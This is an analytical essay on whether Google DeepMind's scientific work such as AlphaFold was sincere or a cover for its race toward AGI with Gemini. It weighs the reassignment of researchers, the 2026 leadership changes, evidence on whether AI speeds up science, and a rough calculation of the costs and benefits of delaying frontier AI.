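People who worry about the AGI race might welcome DeepMind keeping its methods private, because that gives rivals less help. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the company also held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding an unflattering comparison does little to slow a race, and it leaves outsiders with a less accurate picture of how good the models are.

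If Stern is right that permission to publish is worth money, the new rules amounted to a pay cut for researchers. Someone who had accepted 25% less pay in return for the freedom to publish would need a raise of a third to make up for losing it completely. A six-month delay is a milder loss, but it can still be serious, because credit goes to whoever publishes first. In a field as fast-moving as generative AI, another laboratory may well publish the same idea within six months.

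New recruits could take the new rules into account and ask for more money or go elsewhere, but people who had joined under the old rules could only put up with the change, negotiate or leave. Leaving would not necessarily have restored their freedom, because other companies racing to build language models had similar reasons for secrecy. Some could have returned to a university, but they would have had to accept a university salary.

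According to these accounts, the embargo covered generative AI, and DeepMind continued to publish a good deal of science, including the full account of AlphaProof and a paper that openly discussed the AI co-mathematician's failures. A biologist at DeepMind may hardly have noticed the new rules, but would have come under them after moving to the Gemini team. Besides leaving behind a scientific problem, the biologist could then have lost the right to publish promptly.

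### Hiring for science and then reassigning

A laboratory that intends to do science can make the same job offer as one that intends to move its scientists to other work. The difference appears later, in how long the science lasts, whether the scientists can refuse to move, and whether managers already had the move in mind when they hired them.

DeepMind does well on the first of these. It worked on protein structure from 2016 and was still releasing new versions of AlphaFold in 2024. Anyone who joined in 2016 or 2017 had the chance to spend years on the work DeepMind had advertised. The amount of time and money the company spent on this work makes it less likely that the science was only a way to attract recruits.

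Anyone who joined after the merger in April 2023 also has little reason to complain, because Google had announced that the new unit's first big projects would include a series of general models. Researchers who joined between AlphaFold 2's success in late 2020 and the merger would have the strongest grievance. They had just seen DeepMind solve a major problem in biology and could reasonably have expected many similar projects. Some of them may have had little more than a year before the company's priorities changed. But managers hiring in 2021 could not have known that ChatGPT was coming, so a change of plan is more likely than deliberate deception.

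The reassignments also affect later hiring. The Financial Times presented the break-up of the AlphaFold team as an overhaul of the strategy that had made DeepMind a leading laboratory, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. A scientist who reads that report while holding an offer from DeepMind in late 2026 can ask how long her own project will last. If she doubts the answer, she will want more money, a written commitment or a different employer. Google can therefore move scientists to Gemini without hurting recruitment only while most recruits don't expect to be moved, and each well-publicised move makes the next recruit more likely to expect it.

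## What Google DeepMind put first after 2023

How long a recruit's project at Google DeepMind will last depends on what the company puts first. By the end of 2026, she could judge that from more than three years of decisions. A retreat from narrow science would suggest that it was never the whole plan. A willing retreat would support the view that science was a cover for the AGI race, but from outside it looks much like a reluctant one, so it matters who made each decision as well as what changed.

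### Where the AlphaFold researchers went

The Financial Times reported on 29 July 2026 that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the past year, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company. AlphaFold 2's main paper appeared in 2021. If they left at a steady rate over the next five years, the company lost fewer than 6% of them a year, which is unremarkable in an industry where rivals bid heavily for researchers.

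Some press coverage also made the break-up look more abrupt than it was. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* dates it to less than a year after the Nobel Prize, but Hassabis and Jumper won the prize in October 2024, 21 months before the report. The date matters because a laboratory that dissolved a team just after winning a prize would look as though it had wanted the prize. The correct date doesn't fully remove that suspicion, because many of the moves happened more than a year before August 2026, either before the prize or within about ten months of it.

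John Moult thought the team broke up because it had finished its work. "They did it," he told Randolph. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks agreed, and researchers outside DeepMind had already reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold's work, so keeping the team together might have added little to what others were doing. This explains well why the team broke up and is compatible with a sincere commitment to science, but it doesn't explain where everyone went next. Moult also said that a "whole string" of related problems remained unsolved, so DeepMind still had plenty of narrow projects it could have chosen.

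Some of the authors moved to other narrow projects, such as enzyme design, or to Isomorphic Labs, and others moved to projects built on Gemini. A laboratory that had only wanted publicity from proteins would have had little reason to send anyone to enzyme design. Google DeepMind has confirmed both kinds of move but doesn't appear to have said how many people made each, and those numbers would be much more informative than the break-up itself.

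Jumper's move is the hardest to reconcile with a plan for narrow science. The Decoder reports that earlier in 2026 he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, joined "Code Strike", a group Google had assembled to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI at coding. Few people had a better record in scientific AI than Jumper, and Google used him to improve a product in which it was behind. That fits both the cover reading and the overridden reading. Resistance from Jumper or Hassabis would favour the overridden reading, but there is no public evidence that either objected, and Jumper may have volunteered.

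In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went too. An employee told the Financial Times that all three had been "instrumental, important, core members" of the company. Their departures are weak evidence of how Google treated science. Anthropic would be an odd choice for scientists who left because Google had given up on science, since it makes its money from language models, although it had launched a product for biology and drug discovery called Claude Science. The employees who spoke to Nolan gave more ordinary reasons for the wider run of departures, such as frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public.

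Pushmeet Kohli's comment to the Financial Times, "The strategy has evolved", is more useful because he runs the scientific programme. The Next Web took him to mean that DeepMind now builds Gemini-powered research systems "instead of one team per problem". PYMNTS reported that he said DeepMind is now also building such systems, which leaves room for projects devoted to one problem. DeepMind still released AlphaGenome, a project of that kind, in 2025, which supports the PYMNTS account.

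DeepMind said the moves reflected its evolving scientific priorities, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Η Google DeepMind «διέλυσε» την ομάδα του βραβευμένου με Νόμπελ AlphaFold* (2026). That fairly describes a move from proteins to fusion, but it is a strained explanation for moving a Nobel laureate to a team that was trying to sell better coding tools.

### Computing power, staff and money

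The best test of Google DeepMind's priorities would be the shares of its computing power and staff that go to science, but the company does not appear to have published either figure. The share of staff would be the better guide, because a protein predictor needs far less computing power than a frontier language model. A laboratory could give its scientists every chip they asked for and still use only 5% of its chips for science.

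In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), current and former staff say that computing power goes mostly to people with high-priority projects, such as improving Gemini. One of them, Andrew Dai, wanted to build AI that understood images better after Gemini couldn't tell from his photo of a board game who was winning. He concluded that he would never get enough computing power for this at Google, and left to do it elsewhere.

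Google replied that its process balances customers' needs against long-term investment in research. Sundar Pichai has said that when company leaders allocate computing power, they focus on making sure Google DeepMind can build cutting-edge models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". He was describing priorities among Google's divisions, not within the laboratory, but it would be surprising if a laboratory given chips for that reason used most of them for biology.

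Dai's project aimed to improve a general model, so his story isn't evidence that Google neglected science in particular. Noam Shazeer's story is similar. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back, and he became one of the leaders of Gemini. Less than two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Google didn't have enough chips, and managers gave them to whatever seemed most urgent. If even a leader of Gemini could lose chips this way, a scientist could lose them without anyone holding science in contempt.

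Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 from investors that included Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in the same year, roughly 100 times as much. The comparison is crude, since the infrastructure also serves Google's cloud customers and can run scientific software. Still, Google paid more to bring back Shazeer than Isomorphic raised in that round. If Google had expected narrow scientific systems to deliver most of AI's benefits, it would probably have spent its money differently.

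Google had also changed the laboratory's purpose. In April 2024, a year after the merger, Pichai moved the teams that build models from Google Research, its other research division, into Google DeepMind. He said in Google's *Building for our AI future* that this would concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place". Google Research kept a mandate for foundational and applied computer science. Google therefore separated longer-term research from work on the models behind its products, and put DeepMind on the product side.

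This may not have happened against Hassabis's wishes. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports that Hassabis demanded and won more control after an embarrassment over image generation in 2024. If so, he asked for at least some of the responsibilities that drew the laboratory away from science. He may have thought that scientific work would be safer if he also ran the products, or he may simply have wanted to win. In either case, "overridden" doesn't describe his position that year well.

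### Gemini's delays and the push on coding

Concentrating on Gemini worked for a while. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, and this time OpenAI declared a code red. Google then announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. By then Google's strongest available model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that 3.5 Pro was in testing and acknowledged that Google needed to improve at coding and agents.

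A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google fell behind because, in the summer of 2025, it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals worked on coding and agents. On this account, the delay came from concentrating on the wrong product, not from science. If that is right, the delay is weaker evidence that Hassabis is sincere about science. The argument for his sincerity is that his scientific interests set Google back in the race, which they should not have done if they were only for show.

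Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, suggested another explanation after Hassabis stepped aside. In a post that appears in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, he said Hassabis considered other research directions, such as world models, more important to his long-term goal than coding. Shipper is an outsider, but his suggestion fits what Hassabis has published. World models such as Genie are part of DeepMind's work on general agents, not narrow science, so if they distracted Hassabis from coding, he was favoring one route to AGI over another.

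Both explanations weaken the argument that science held Google back, which is some of the best evidence for the view that the science-first approach was overridden. They also give little support to the view that science was a cover for the AGI race, because nobody in these accounts describes using AlphaFold's reputation to help Gemini.

Once Google noticed the problem, its behavior largely fit the definition of a race. The same engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and said people pushed themselves "because it is a race". The engineer had often seen Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, working closely on Gemini, but had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was frequently in the London office and regularly visited the one in Mountain View, California. One employee's impression is weak evidence. If it is accurate, though,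 it counts somewhat against the view that Hassabis built up DeepMind's scientific reputation for the sake of Gemini, since he would then probably have been more involved in Gemini itself.

### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August Pichai divided Hassabis's job in two. In his memo to staff, Pichai put Hassabis's new role under AGI and science, and the laboratory's work under a separate heading. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, would oversee Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers. Hassabis also sent staff a memo, but neither memo mentions Kohli's programme or names anyone to run it.

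Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier", and that it had never been more important to shape the future of AGI and science. He said the changes would let the company do both, but he gave the two tasks to different people, and Kavukcuoglu got most of the engineers. Hassabis kept Isomorphic Labs, but would only advise at Google DeepMind. If managers disagree about whether a good researcher should work on fusion or on Gemini, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai will decide, not Hassabis.

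Hassabis did not hint at a defeat in his memo. He wrote that he had decided this was the right time to hand over daily operations, that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while", and that Google had everything it needed to lead. This is weak evidence that he was not defeated, because an executive with a grievance would be unlikely to mention it in a memo his employer was about to publish.

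Hassabis wrote in the memo that it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world", and that there was no better way than to help cure diseases like cancer. A critic can fairly say that he was treating medicine as an advertisement for AI. But the advertisement would succeed only if the cures worked, and patients who recovered would have little reason to care about the motive.

People close to the events disagree about why Hassabis stepped aside. Two people familiar with his thinking told Semafor that nobody had pushed him out, that the move was at least a year in the making, and that he had struggled to enjoy being a technology executive. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* played down the change because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. But a dozen people told the Financial Times that Google was moving control of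 AI to California to commercialise Gemini and catch its rivals, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*.

Google disputes the second account. Its spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The company also told Axios that Jeff Dean's departure, announced the same day, was unconnected. It did not attribute the leadership change to late models. The denial about Mountain View is hard to accept in full, because Kavukcuoglu works there and oversight of Gemini moved there with him. But the two accounts of Hassabis's departure are compatible, since he may have wanted to leave a job he disliked while Google wanted someone closer to its products to do it.

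Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5%. If investors had thought Hassabis's love of science was the main thing holding Gemini back, they might have welcomed the news. But Dean's departure makes the fall harder to interpret, and a day's trading can't settle what caused it.

The timing gives a little evidence about who moved the scientists. Kavukcuoglu had taken over much of Gemini's daily management before Jumper and Adler joined the coding team in early 2026, so he or Pichai may well have arranged the move. Hassabis was still chief executive, however, as he was when most of the other AlphaFold researchers changed jobs. Someone may have overruled him privately, but the public record fits at least as well with his having agreed or paid little attention.

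### Weapons, the Pentagon and a late safety report

Google's commitments on safety and ethics help show what the company gave up when it was in a hurry or had a large customer to please, though they are not evidence about AlphaFold. In 2018, after a backlash over a military contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

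More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June and cited the agreement. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called its restrictions "meaningless weasel words". In May a group in London began trying to unionise, which Nolan traces to the loss of the pledge. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

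In Google's defence, "any lawful purpose" need not mean weapons, and much of the military's use of a language model may be routine work such as summarising documents. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. That penalty is consistent with the overridden reading, but Anthropic showed that a company with far less money than Google could refuse.

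The decisions clearly overrode the wishes of many people at DeepMind, but there is less reason to think they overrode those of Hassabis. He and James Manyika co-wrote the 2025 blog post that announced the new principles. He may have signed it reluctantly, but it was his public position. DeepMind's scientific reputation does not seem to have protected anyone here either. Its researchers expected more of their employer than the staff of an ordinary defence contractor would, and they protested loudly when it disappointed them.

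Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety report on it some weeks later. In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers complained that the delay broke a transparency promise Google had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and it had described the first version of the model as experimental.

The delay may have harmed nobody, particularly if the testing was finished before the release. But people who used the model in those first weeks could not check what Google had found. Hassabis had said publicly that he would advocate not moving fast, yet his laboratory released the model before the paperwork was ready. A developer that feared losing users to its rivals would do this whether or not it cared about science, so we can tell from the episode that Google DeepMind was racing, but not why.

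### Gemini 4 and Hassabis's new role

By the end of November 2026, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship, followed by versions called Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. The Financial Times judged that these models had restored Google's standing at the top of industry benchmarks. In an interview with the newspaper, Kavukcuoglu stated plainly what Google DeepMind now puts first, saying that "being at the frontier is priority zero".

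In a fuller version of the interview, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, Kavukcuoglu described reaching AGI first as the company's fixed aim. That aim leaves little room for the extra decade or two Hassabis said he would have liked.

Kavukcuoglu denies that the laboratory changed its strategy when he replaced Hassabis. He said the recovery came from investments the company had settled on six or seven months earlier, which would have been in April or May, when Hassabis was still chief executive. Kavukcuoglu had some reason to play down any break with a colleague of 13 years, but the dates suggest that Google could put frontier AI first without first removing Hassabis.

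Kavukcuoglu also helps settle disputes within Google over its AI chips. He acknowledged that teams would compete for computing power and budgets, but said this was not zero-sum because their work fed into one another's. This is partly true for science. Scientists who use Co-Scientist benefit from the chips used to train the next Gemini, but those who want to build a new specialised predictor benefit much less and have to compete for chips with Gemini, the company's highest priority.

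Hassabis seems to be doing what he said he would. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the two still worked closely together, but that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from frontier language models. At Isomorphic Labs he has IsoDDE, a set of models that predict how molecules interact with their targets and help researchers choose candidate drugs. As chair he also speaks about the dangers of AI. In October he argued for a certification process that is proportionate to the risks and can adapt quickly as the technology changes, according to The News' *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*. All this still fits the reading that he was overridden, though he gained the freedom to do it by giving up control of the laboratory.

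Exame, citing a Wall Street Journal profile from October, reports that Hassabis has also shortened his AGI forecast from three to five years to two to three. By his estimate, AGI should exist by 2029. Isomorphic Labs was founded in 2021, and drugs usually take ten years to develop, so a drug it started immediately would be ready in about 2031. Hassabis hoped narrow systems would produce cures while the world developed AGI slowly, but if both figures are right, most of those cures will arrive after AGI.

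## The promise of faster science as a reason to build frontier AI

Hassabis is no longer the only head of an AI company who promises cures. By late 2026, faster science had become one of the industry's standard reasons for building frontier AI, the most capable general models. If that reason is good, DeepMind could have defended Gemini on its merits and hardly needed AlphaFold as cover. If it is weak, AlphaFold's good reputation may be helping several companies, not just Google.

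### How the promise spread

Dario Amodei, the CEO of DeepMind's rival Anthropic, made the most detailed version of this promise in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and ran as millions of copies. He guessed that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Most cancer would disappear, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and people might live to 150. To support his case for this general AI, he cited DeepMind's AlphaFold as a "proof of principle", while noting that it was a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

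Amodei also explained why Anthropic had said so little about benefits like these. He wrote that AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists, or as if they want to distract people from the dangers. Anthropic has since talked about them more openly. In October 2025, it launched a version of its Claude models for life scientists, and its head of biology said it wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company introduced a fuller product in June 2026 in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026).

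OpenAI's programme is larger. In July 2026 it offered 100,000 academics free use of its best models, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). By 10 August it had applications for up to 65,000 places and decided to fill the first 10,000 by lottery. In November it raised the eventual total to 200,000, according to OpenAI's *Science* news page. The original offer was part of a commitment to spend more than $250 million on scientific research by 2027, and each researcher's access was worth about $200 a month, according to Srugim's *OpenAI מחלקת מנוי חינם לעשרות אלפים*. At that price, a year's access for 100,000 people would be worth $240 million, so much of the commitment may consist of OpenAI's own product. The company described faster discovery in *Our new blog for science* as one of the most impactful ways to advance its mission of making AGI benefit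 everyone.

Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, has the most direct version of the plan. In his announcement, Dean said the company would "automate the experimental loop", the cycle in which researchers try something, look at the result and decide what to try next. Its aims include better medicines, according to pharmaphorum's *Google defectors set up AI-based scientific method company*. But it will begin by automating machine learning research, with its founders as the first customers. Alphabet is an investor and will supply computing power, Nolan reports.

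In November 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI. The department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, train scientific models on it and build agents that can test hypotheses. It hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In the order, Trump also says that America is in a race for global dominance in AI, so he gives both science and rivalry as reasons for the programme.

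None of these organisations sets out its full reasoning in one place, but the shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. Faster science would be enormously valuable, and AI can provide it.
2. Providing it takes general frontier models, because narrow tools are not enough.
3. The benefits justify building those models at the present pace.

Amodei clearly accepts the first two claims, but it is not clear that he accepts the last. In 2024 he wrote that the risks were the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future, and in 2026 he called on the industry to slow down.

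### Whether AI makes science faster

AlphaFold provides some of the best evidence that AI can speed up science. The Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, and that these tended to be less similar to known structures. AlphaFold seems to have helped experimenters rather than replaced them, probably because they can use its predictions to interpret data that was useless before. Some of the 40% may reflect the kind of laboratory that adopts new tools early, rather than the effect of AlphaFold itself. Hassabis's own account of drug development also makes clear that getting from a protein structure to a treatment takes much more work.

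In a much larger study of the natural sciences, the Nature paper *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and came to lead research projects more than a year earlier. But AI research covered about a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

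The likely explanation is that AI works best where plenty of data already exists, so scientists who use it crowd into the same well-studied areas. Each of them may gain while scientists as a group explore less. The comparison is weakened by the fact that ambitious and well-funded scientists were probably quicker to take up AI and would have published more anyway. Most of the papers also used older methods, not frontier agents. AlphaFold may be an exception to the narrowing, because it gave biologists predictions for proteins nobody had studied.

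Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), two computer scientists, argue in *Could AI Slow Science?* that output is the wrong measure of scientific progress, because the number of papers has grown enormously over the past century without a matching growth in important discoveries. If progress is limited by how fast scientists can absorb new work and rethink their theories, writing papers faster won't speed it up and could even slow it down. Astronomers who believed that the planets went round the Earth kept their theory going for centuries by adding more circles to it, and a machine that fitted the circles better might have delayed Copernicus's Sun-centred theory.

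They also worry about errors. A common mistake is to let information from the test data into the training data, which makes a model look far more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan have collected hundreds of papers affected by problems like this. Scientists who use AI without understanding it well can therefore produce false results faster than before.

Mathematics is a good test of whether they are right, because AI has increased output there abruptly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about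 9% of the problems.

People can't check mathematical results nearly as fast as AI can produce them. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another 14, and only about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean that a computer could check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Only 17 of the manuscripts were withdrawn or revised, but few people had had time to read them. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about 28 years to check all 722.

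Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help show how good the model is, because the significance of its 372 successes depends on whether the other problems were as easy or much harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics.

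A Lean proof doesn't remove all of the work either. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues studied OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a computer has checked only the Lean proof, and mathematicians still have to check the one in the paper.

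OpenAI partly agrees with this diagnosis. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand its latest results. One of those results, a 1,147-page proof about the theory that underlies particle physics, remains unpublished while five physicists decide what to do with it. Results are waiting for people to understand them, though the backlog could shrink if models become good at explaining proofs as well as finding them.

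In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement that AI companies harm the field when they treat its open problems as benchmarks, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. Many of their colleagues use AI anyway. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution, which suggests that most authors used it for smaller jobs.

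AI clearly helps scientists produce more, and in at least one case it has helped them produce useful new protein structures. There is much weaker evidence that discoveries are increasing across science as a whole or that patients are benefiting. That may change quickly, because the systems have improved a lot since most of the papers in Hao's collection appeared.

### Whether science needs frontier models

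The case for narrow tools is that they already do some of the most valuable work and are much harder to lose control of. Amodei thinks these tools miss most of what AI could do for biology. He argues that people mistakenly picture AI as a way to analyse data, whereas he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs robots or human assistants, and invents new methods.

Amodei's argument depends on his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Scientists had known about the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. A reader who knew all of biology might have realized this much sooner. Amodei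 adds that the same few researchers tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He concludes that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often.

This is a good argument for breadth, since no protein predictor could have revealed what CRISPR was for, but it is weaker as a forecast. The same researchers may keep succeeding partly because early success brings them money, equipment and the best students. CRISPR's potential is also easy to see in hindsight, but biologists know of countless other curiosities in bacteria, and testing which are useful takes time.

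Nor does a tenfold increase in the major discoveries automatically produce a tenfold increase in progress. Suppose they account for half of it and the other half continues at its present speed. The total is then

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5

times the present rate. At that rate, five to ten years would bring about 27 to 55 years' worth of progress, roughly half of what Amodei predicts. He would reply that everything else in biology mostly follows from the major discoveries. That is plausible over a few decades, but the follow-up work involves growing cells, breeding animals and treating patients, which he himself lists among the things that limit how much intelligence can achieve.

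Amodei is more cautious about physics. He writes that particle physicists have too little data to choose between their theories, so even superintelligence might not help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. This is awkward for Hassabis, who wants AGI partly to explain things like time and gravity.

The strongest recent evidence for general models comes from mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which it grows noticeably faster, like n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain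 it. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no software to guide its search. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve could not have worked this way, because they need a program that scores each attempt.

OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly all of the 722 manuscripts came from one agent answering one prompt. Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. His caution is fair, but it concerns how much help the model had. The Erdős proof is correct however the model found it, and it came from a system that nobody had built for the purpose. Relying on narrow tools for all of science would mean giving up on mathematics of this kind or waiting for people to do it.

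It is unclear how much this matters to anyone's health. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that better mathematics could speed up medicine and engineering, and OpenAI's claim to have disproved an assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems might eventually matter to computational biology. But physicists already successfully use the theory behind the 1,147-page proof, and few of them were waiting for the proof. Most of the results that best support the need for general models are far from producing the benefits that make the promise of faster science attractive.

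In biology, general models look more like assistants. Claude Science has a general agent that searches databases, runs analyses and uses specialised models such as OpenFold3 and Boltz-2, which predict molecular structures. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours, told Anthropic that it did certain analyses in about a tenth of the usual time, and his group checked the results independently. If analysis takes a fifth of a project's time, this would shorten the whole project by 18%. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist, and his team used to take up to two years to write a long review of his field. He now has about ten, many of them more than 100 pages long. They could be very useful, but they also add to what his colleagues have to read, which is the problem Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Anthropic chose these examples, and it reports no comparison with scientists who had only the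 specialised tools.

OpenAI's main example in biology has a similar pattern. Thousands of its agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). Scientists had already spent much longer on the experiments that produced the data, and testing the agents' list of possible mechanisms would also take them much longer.

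Even if science benefits from general models, it might not need better ones straight away. Researchers could spend years finding out what the models of 2026 can do, particularly now that OpenAI plans to give them to 200,000 people. A laboratory that stopped making its models more capable could still improve the tools around them, build more specialised predictors and automate experiments, and the scientific work that companies already cite would continue. The industry needs to show that the next model would add enough to justify the extra risk, which it cannot do by listing what present models have achieved.

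### What a year's delay would cost

The claim about pace is the one that a simple calculation can help with. Suppose frontier AI would save six million lives a year once it exists, about a tenth of all the deaths in the world. Delaying it by a year would then cost six million lives. Suppose also that the delay would give researchers time to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, which would cost 8.2 billion lives. The delay breaks even when the lives it is expected to save equal the lives it costs:

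reduction in risk × 8,200,000,000 = 6,000,000

reduction in risk ≈ 0.0007

The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points (1 in 1,370), for example from 5% to below 4.93%.

If narrow tools would save half of the six million lives anyway, only three million are lost to the delay and the threshold halves, which makes caution easier to justify. The table applies the same calculation to the decade or two that Hassabis said he would have liked.

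| Delay | Threshold if nothing else saves the lives | Threshold if narrow tools save half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 points | 0.04 points |
| 10 years | 0.73 points | 0.37 points |
| 20 years | 1.46 points | 0.73 points |

These are low thresholds for anyone who thinks AI poses a serious risk of extinction. A person who puts the risk at 10% and believes that ten more years of research would cut it to 9% should favor waiting the ten years. Waiting even one year makes no sense for someone who puts the risk below 0.07%, because eliminating a risk that small would not justify the delay.

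The six million figure is made up and could be far too low. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most diseases and slow ageing, then much of the world's death toll, around 60 million people a year, might depend on when such AI arrives. The threshold for one year's delay would rise to about 0.7 points, and for twenty years to almost 15. Few people who worry about AI think delay would help that much. The best argument against waiting therefore rests on the most extravagant hopes for AI, though a system that could fulfil them would presumably be more dangerous than one that only helped with drug design.

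The estimate could also be too high in the short run. Drugs take so long to develop that delaying a model by a year would not cause six million deaths the following year, and other advances might help some of the people at risk in the meantime.

Counting lives equally also leaves out how many years each person would lose. Disease mostly kills older people, while extinction would kill everyone. If each of the six million would have gained 20 years, and the average person alive has 40 years left, the threshold measured in years of life is half as high. Counting people who have not yet been born lowers it much further, since extinction would prevent all of their lives and a delay would prevent hardly any. Philosophers disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death, and the threshold depends heavily on the answer.

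The calculation leaves out harms short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic or a government that uses AI to keep itself in power. It also leaves out benefits other than longer lives, including relief from pain and poverty. A more capable AI might prevent some other catastrophe, so delaying it could add risk as well as remove it. The two sides of the calculation are also not equally certain, because people can count deaths from malaria but can't measure a change of 0.07 points in the risk of extinction.

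The calculation's biggest omission is whether a delay would make AI safer. It would do so only if researchers used the time well and less careful developers did not use it to catch up. The calculation therefore applies to an industry-wide delay, because a pause by one company would cause few extra deaths and do little for safety.

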